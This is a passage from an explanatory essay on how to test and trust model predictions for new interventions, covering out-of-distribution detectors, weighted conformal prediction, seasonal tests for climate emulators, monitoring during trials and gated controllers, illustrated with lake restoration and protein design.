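Here Y contains the activity of each measured gene after each genetic change, and b is the average activity. G describes the measured genes, P describes the altered genes, and W is the fitted link between them. The researchers took P from experiments on a different type of cell, so the model had information about genes that nobody had altered in the cells of interest. This model consistently outperformed all the others, while training on large collections of unaltered cells helped only a little.

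Its predictions were more accurate for genes that were more similar between the two cell types. This suggests that similarity to the original cells could help show when it is safe to transfer a prediction to new ones. But if measuring that similarity requires altering the same genes in the new cells, the laboratory will already have the result it wanted to predict. A practical warning score would have to use only measurements of unaltered cells or of a small number of trial alterations.

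## How can a check be tested, and what can it guarantee?

A laboratory can test a warning score for gene predictions by altering some genes and measuring how wrong the predictions were, but the result depends heavily on which genes it alters. The water authority has the same problem with its lakes.

### Choosing the test cases

Suppose the authority's archive covers phosphorus cuts, fish removal, replanting and dredging. The usual test sets aside a random tenth of the records. Most dredged lakes in that tenth closely resemble dredged lakes in the remaining records, so the test mainly shows how the detector handles familiar interventions. A harder test leaves out every dredged lake, fits the model and the detector to the rest, and compares the detector's scores with the model's errors on the dredged lakes. The authority can repeat this for each kind of intervention. It should look at the worst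 result as well as the average, because the next proposal may be the kind the detector handles worst.

The errors should also come from interventions carried out for the test, because accurate predictions of archived outcomes do not rule out confounding. In a simulator, matched runs from the same state avoid this problem, as in Vakalis's audit. For real lakes, the authority would have to choose at random which ones to dredge.

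Finally, the test should include proposals that the search produces. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner's search determines which parts of a learned model matter most. Ordinary records may contain little information about those parts. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Another group had already made and measured all 8,192 combinations of the two. Fannjiang and colleagues could therefore train a model on a few hundred combinations, let a search choose from all of them, and look up the true brightness of whatever it chose.

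Few systems are small enough for this, so the authority would have to test a sample of proposals, perhaps in ponds. The sample should include some that the detector flagged. Otherwise, the authority learns how many bad proposals get through but not how many good ones it is rejecting.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector catches 18 of 20 bad proposals, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If 30 unflagged proposals all turn out well, the failure rate among unflagged proposals could still be nearly 10%.

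### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

Nobody can yet check a climate emulator's predictions for 2080 against observed weather. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing emulators across seasons instead. If an emulator is trained only on northern winters, summer data test it on warmer, moister air under the same laws of physics.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested whether a change of season is a good substitute for a change of decade. They trained up to 200 small networks in each of four regions to predict monthly rainfall from three other weather variables. They trained each network design twice, once on one season to predict the opposite one, and once on 1979–1988 to predict 2019–2025. In three regions, designs that did better across seasons also tended to do better across decades. In the fourth, the change between decades was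 apparently too weak to separate good designs from bad ones. They suggest that users can recognise such cases in advance by comparing test errors with training errors, but this comparison needs data from the later period, which a user interested in 2080 does not have.

They then tested seven designs of emulator for small-scale processes such as clouds, including the five best entries in a public competition. They trained 336 models, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the other three seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they measured a ratio:

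error of the model trained on season A and tested on season B / error of a model trained and tested on season B

If a model trained on winter data has an error of 3 on summer data, and a model trained on summer data has an error of 2 on the same data, the ratio of their errors is 1.5.

They used the energy distance to measure how much two seasons differ. This is twice the average distance between a random state from one season and a random state from the other, minus, for each season, the average distance between two random states from that season. For example, if winter temperatures are 0 or 2 degrees and summer temperatures are 10 or 12, all equally likely, the energy distance is 2 × 10 − 1 − 1 = 18.

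The error ratio generally rose with the energy distance, but the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.57 depending on how the results were grouped, so distance was informative but far from sufficient. For surface radiation, models trained on winter or summer did better in spring than in autumn, although spring was farther away by this measure. Spring was closer in the variables that matter most for radiation, such as humidity for winter-trained models and sunlight for summer-trained ones.

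The seasonal test is easy to run because it uses existing data. However, carbon dioxide changes little between seasons, so the test would not detect an emulator that attributes the ocean's effect to carbon dioxide, as ACE2-ERA5 did. The test ranks models by robustness but does not estimate how large their errors will be in a new climate.

### From a score to an alarm

After measuring a detector's error rates, the authority still has to choose a threshold, and the best choice depends on how common bad proposals are. When they are rare, most flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example with 10 bad proposals in 1,000. If 20 of the 1,000 are unreliable, the same detector, with its 90% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, flags 116 proposals, of which only 18 (16%) are unreliable. It misses the other two unreliable proposals, which are among the 884 it does not flag.

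Now suppose 300 of the 1,000 proposals are unreliable, which is quite possible after a search because of the optimiser's curse. The detector then flags 340 proposals, and 79% of the flags are correct. But 30 of the 660 unflagged proposals are unreliable, so an unflagged proposal is about 20 times as likely to be unreliable as before. A threshold that works for ordinary records may therefore let through too many unreliable proposals from a search, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

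Whether the detector is worth using also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first case, the detector prevents 18 bad interventions and delays 98 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad intervention does more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times as much harm as a delay. In the second case, it is worthwhile if a bad intervention does more than about a quarter as much harm as a delay. If a bad intervention does 50 times as much harm as a delay, the authority should flag any proposal with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being bad.

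### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an interval that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, whatever model made the prediction. The interval shows how wrong the prediction might be, which an alarm does not show.

The simplest version needs records that the model did not train on. Suppose the authority holds back nine lakes, and the model's errors on them are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 micrograms of phosphorus per litre. If a tenth lake comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine known errors, which is 8. The prediction plus or minus 8 is therefore an 80% interval.

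In general, for n held-back records and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the kth-smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If k is larger than n, the interval is infinite. Nine lakes can't support a 95% interval, for instance, because k would be 10.

A poor model gets wide intervals, but they still contain the true value at the stated rate. This guarantee requires only that the ten lakes be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A search breaks this assumption because it chooses the tenth lake's plan for its high prediction, and the other nine plans were not chosen that way.

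### Weighting the records

If the authority knows how the search chooses, it can correct for this. Each held-back record gets a weight:

v(x) = probability that the search proposes x / probability that x occurs in the records

Suppose that a third of the records involve deep phosphorus cuts, but two thirds of the search's proposals do. Deep cuts then have a weight of 2 and shallow cuts a weight of ½. Let the three held-back lakes with deep cuts be the ones with errors of 7, 8 and 9. For a new proposal with a deep cut, the calculation is as follows:

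1. Add up the weights. The six shallow cuts contribute 3, the three deep cuts 6 and the new proposal 2, for a total of 11.
2. Treat the new proposal's own error as infinite, since nobody knows it yet.
3. Starting from the smallest error, add up the weights until they reach 80% of the total. The eight smallest errors have 7/11 of the weight, or 64%, and all nine have 9/11, or 82%.

The margin is therefore 9 instead of 8. If the new proposal had a weight of 6 and the other weights stayed the same, the nine known errors together would have only 9/15, or 60%, of the total weight, and the interval would be infinite. This happens whenever the new proposal has more than 20% of the total weight, so the method gives no finite interval when the records contain too little that resembles the proposal.

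Holding back records is wasteful when there are few of them. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore developed a version that uses every record for both training and calibration. The difficulty is that the search depends on the model and the model depends on the records, so removing one record would change what the search proposes. They call this feedback covariate shift. Their method works through possible outcomes for the proposal one at a time:

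1. Pick a possible outcome y and pretend that the authority has carried out the proposal and observed y.
2. For each real record, retrain the model without that record but with the pretended one. Note the new model's error on the omitted record, and how likely a search with the new model would be to propose the omitted record's plan. Divide that probability by the probability of the plan in the original data to get the record's weight.
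3. Do the same for the proposal, using a model trained on all the real records.
4. Keep y if the proposal's error is no larger than the weighted 90% point of all the errors.

The outcomes that remain form a 90% set. With 96 records and 111 possible outcomes, finding this set requires training more than 10,000 models, although a shortcut reduces the number to 97 for some simple models.

The method also needs some randomness in the search, so that its probabilities are meaningful. Fannjiang and colleagues chose proteins with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), where a higher λ means stronger optimisation. Across 2,000 trials per setting, the 90% sets for blue fluorescence contained the true value at most 92.4% of the time, so they were hardly wider than necessary. But with little data and strong optimisation, many of them covered the entire range of brightness the proteins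 can have, so they were correct but gave the designer no information.

In a second experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues used millions of measured sequences to design the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Almost no sets were infinite for λ up to 4. At λ = 7, the search proposed proteins with higher predicted values, but more than 17% of the sets were infinite. They suggest using these results to decide how hard to optimise, and here they would stop at λ = 4 or 5. This may be the most practical use of the method, since designers can use it to see when a stronger search has stopped being informative.

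### What the guarantee averages over

A 90% guarantee is an average over repeated draws of the records and the proposal, so a particular proposal's chance of lying in its interval may not be 90%. If nine tenths of a search's proposals are modest and their intervals are right 98% of the time, intervals for the remaining tenth could be right only 18% of the time and the average would still be 90%. The authority might care most about those unusual proposals.

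If the search makes 100 proposals and the authority picks the one whose interval looks best, the guarantee no longer covers that choice unless the weights also account for this second selection.

The weighted method needs correct weights, and its guarantee holds when they are known, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains. Protein engineers often know the weights because they generated the original variants at random and programmed the search. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates its predictions on patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment, and weights each patient by the inverse of their probability of receiving it. The proof assumes that these probabilities are known, but researchers using hospital records usually have to estimate them.

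All these methods also assume that the same input leads to the same distribution of outcomes in the records and after the intervention. This assumption is reasonable for proteins, because a protein's brightness does not depend on why someone made it. The assumption fails under confounding. For example, if the districts that cut phosphorus also removed fish, the outcome in a district that cuts phosphorus but keeps its fish may fall outside the conformal interval far more often than the guarantee allows.

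### Several rounds

An authority that learns from each intervention before choosing the next has a harder problem, because each intervention changes the data behind later choices. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in principle handle any such dependence, as long as the data have a joint probability density. But the general formula requires the user to know the probability of every order in which the data could have arrived, and ten data points have about 3.6 million possible orders.

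When the search is the only source of change and its probabilities are known, the calculation is easier but still grows quickly with each round. Starting from 32 records, the fifth round involves about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues keep only the most recent rounds, and keeping two reduces the count to 1,332 terms. On the fluorescent proteins, this approximation kept coverage at or above the target in all five rounds, while the one-round method fell below it in rounds two to four. With neural networks, the intervals were occasionally infinite. Limiting how far each round's search could move from the earlier data made them finite again without losing coverage.

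Prinster and colleagues see a general dilemma here: "To control is to change, but statistics requires consistency." The further an intervention moves a system from its past behavior, the weaker the guarantees that past data can support.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the guarantee to limit how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. The limit depends on data from the safe policy and the level of risk the user chooses. The authority could start from its past restoration practice and allow itself larger departures as results come in. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses a related mistake, reusing an old threshold after changing the policy. The new policy leads to new trajectories, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. The paper adds a margin based on how much the two policies'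 trajectories can differ.

### Comparing predictions with results during a trial

Once an intervention has begun, the authority can compare what happens with what the model predicted. This comparison provides much more direct evidence than any score computed beforehand, and it can reveal errors that no earlier check could find, including those caused by confounding.

In the first lake example, the authority cuts a turbid lake's inflow from 0.53 to 0.45. A model that omits phosphorus recycling predicts that the concentration will fall from 1.49 to 0.83 within one unit of time, but it actually falls only to about 1.43. With measurement errors of 0.05, the authority can be sure that the model is wrong long before the lake settles, and it has lost little except the cost of the cut.

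*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) automates this comparison for simulated control tasks. Its detector uses five networks trained to reconstruct the next state from the current state and a compressed version of the next state. The networks reconstruct common transitions well but rare ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold taken from the training environment.

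They tested it on four tasks, with 2,000 episodes per task. Half the episodes were unaltered, a quarter had random disturbances to the actions, and a quarter had changed physics, such as different gravity. The detector's overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for the best of four earlier detectors on each task. For changed physics alone, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.86, and an earlier detector was slightly better on two tasks. Training the networks to reconstruct the state two steps ahead made the alarms more accurate but delayed them.

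The title's claim of guaranteed detection is too strong. The threshold is set using only familiar transitions, so it can limit the rate of false alarms on them. How many unfamiliar transitions exceed it depends on how different they are, and if gravity changes by a thousandth, nearly all of them will look normal.

### When a trial comes too late

Monitoring works well if the authority can stop and undo the intervention once the results diverge from the prediction. In some systems, doing so becomes impossible with little warning.

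When the clear lake's inflow rises from 0.53 to 0.70, the model without recycling predicts that the concentration will rise from 0.54 and level off at 0.70. If the authority measures the lake every three units of time, the first measurement will be about 0.76, against a prediction of 0.69. That gap is only slightly larger than a typical measurement error. The second measurement, about 0.95, will clearly contradict the prediction, but the lake passes 0.971 less than 0.2 units later. After that, the lake will stay turbid even if the inflow returns to 0.53. Measuring continuously would help, because the gap reaches 0.10 after about four units, which leaves two units to react.

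Staging the intervention is safer still. The authority could raise the inflow of one pond, or raise the lake's inflow in small steps and wait for the lake to settle after each one. At an inflow of 0.60 the lake is still clear, but its slower recovery from disturbances would be a warning. Neither approach is available for an intervention that has its full effect at once, such as introducing a new species or performing an operation, and monitoring can then only measure the damage. Staging also helps little when the harm appears years after the last chance to stop, or when a pond behaves differently from the lake it represents.

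### CausalNav's three gates

Another option is to let the model influence decisions only when it passes certain tests, and otherwise to fall back on an established policy. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *CausalNav*, built a controller that does this. A learned model simulates several simple action sequences, eight steps ahead, and gives advice to a trained policy. The advice has to pass three gates:

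1. Reliability. During training, the controller compares the model's one-step squared error with the natural variance of the next state. With two possible actions, advice gets full weight if this ratio is 0.35 or less and none if it is 0.70 or more.
2. Margin. The more strongly the policy prefers one action, the less weight the advice gets.
3. Agreement. The advice counts only if the model and the policy favour the same action.

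The system had the best average rank of ten methods on two simulated tasks, each run in normal conditions and with changed physics. The learned model could not have improved these results, because the third gate prevents advice from changing which action the policy prefers, and the tests always used the preferred action. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the full system scored 12 points lower than its closest competitor in normal conditions and 12 points higher with a longer, heavier pole. Both differences were far smaller than the uncertainty of about 90 points.

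More accurate models did not help more, either. Across ten training runs, how accurately the model recovered the true causal links had a correlation of −0.15 with the system's advantage, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is unsurprising because the model could not change the action, so the result is weak evidence about whether accuracy would matter in a system that followed the model's advice.

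On Pendulum, the other task, the system rejected the model's advice in all ten runs. It turns the model off whenever a task has more than two actions, and Pendulum has five, so it did not even train a model there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this rule after seeing both tasks. They present the result as a success because an earlier version that relied more on planning had scored 34 to 54 points worse than the fallback. They credit the reliability gate with detecting the problem from prediction error alone, although the rule does not depend on prediction error.

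Another weakness of the reliability gate for new interventions is that it fixes its verdict during training, so it cannot react if the pole later becomes longer or the lake's fish disappear. Combining it with a monitor like that of Prashant and colleagues would address this. The agreement gate is safe because the authority follows a model only when it recommends what the authority would have done anyway, which also makes the model useless to the authority.

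### Limits on what familiar data can teach

Some failures would remain even with unlimited records. Suppose familiar plans are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the unfamiliar plans all lie between 0.8 and 1, and in another they all lie between 0 and 0.2. The training data are identical in both cases, so a given method will produce the same detector. If it flags everything above 0.8, it catches every unfamiliar plan in the first case and none in the second. Also flagging everything below 0.2 would catch them all in either case, but it would double the share of familiar plans falsely flagged from 20% to 40%. If the unfamiliar plans could lie anywhere on the scale, only a detector that flags everything would be sure to catch them.

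Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studies this problem with formal learning theory. A task is learnable if, given enough data, some method comes close to the best possible performance in every situation the theory allows. Fang proves that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in several settings. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, as in the example. These results are less discouraging in practice because some of their conditions may not hold. Fang also gives conditions under which detection is learnable. For an intervention, this means someone has to restrict what the unfamiliar cases could look like, for instance by running the search in advance.

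Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. The original definition requires a single amount of data to be enough for every allowed situation, while the weaker one lets the amount vary with the situation. A user who does not know which situation applies may therefore not know whether the available records are enough.

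The limit on causal conclusions is more severe and can be calculated. In the earlier drug example, half the patients went without the drug, and 14% of them died. If nobody had received it, those deaths would still amount to 7% of the whole group. The records don't show what would have happened to the other half without the drug, so the overall death rate could be anything from 7% to 57%. By the same reasoning, if everyone had received the drug, the rate could be anything from 20.5% to 70.5%. Giving the drug to everyone rather than no one could therefore prevent up to 36.5 deaths per 100 patients or cause up to 63.5.

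For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. More records make the estimates of its endpoints more precise but don't narrow the range. Without further assumptions, neither observational data nor a detector computed from the same data can establish whether the drug helps or harms.

Assumptions can narrow the range. One example is the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and survival. A randomised trial removes the need for that assumption because it assigns treatment by a known procedure. If the authority picks lakes for treatment by lottery, it knows each lake's probability of treatment, and so it knows the weights required for a conformal interval. The interval's guarantee applies on average to lakes like those in the lottery.
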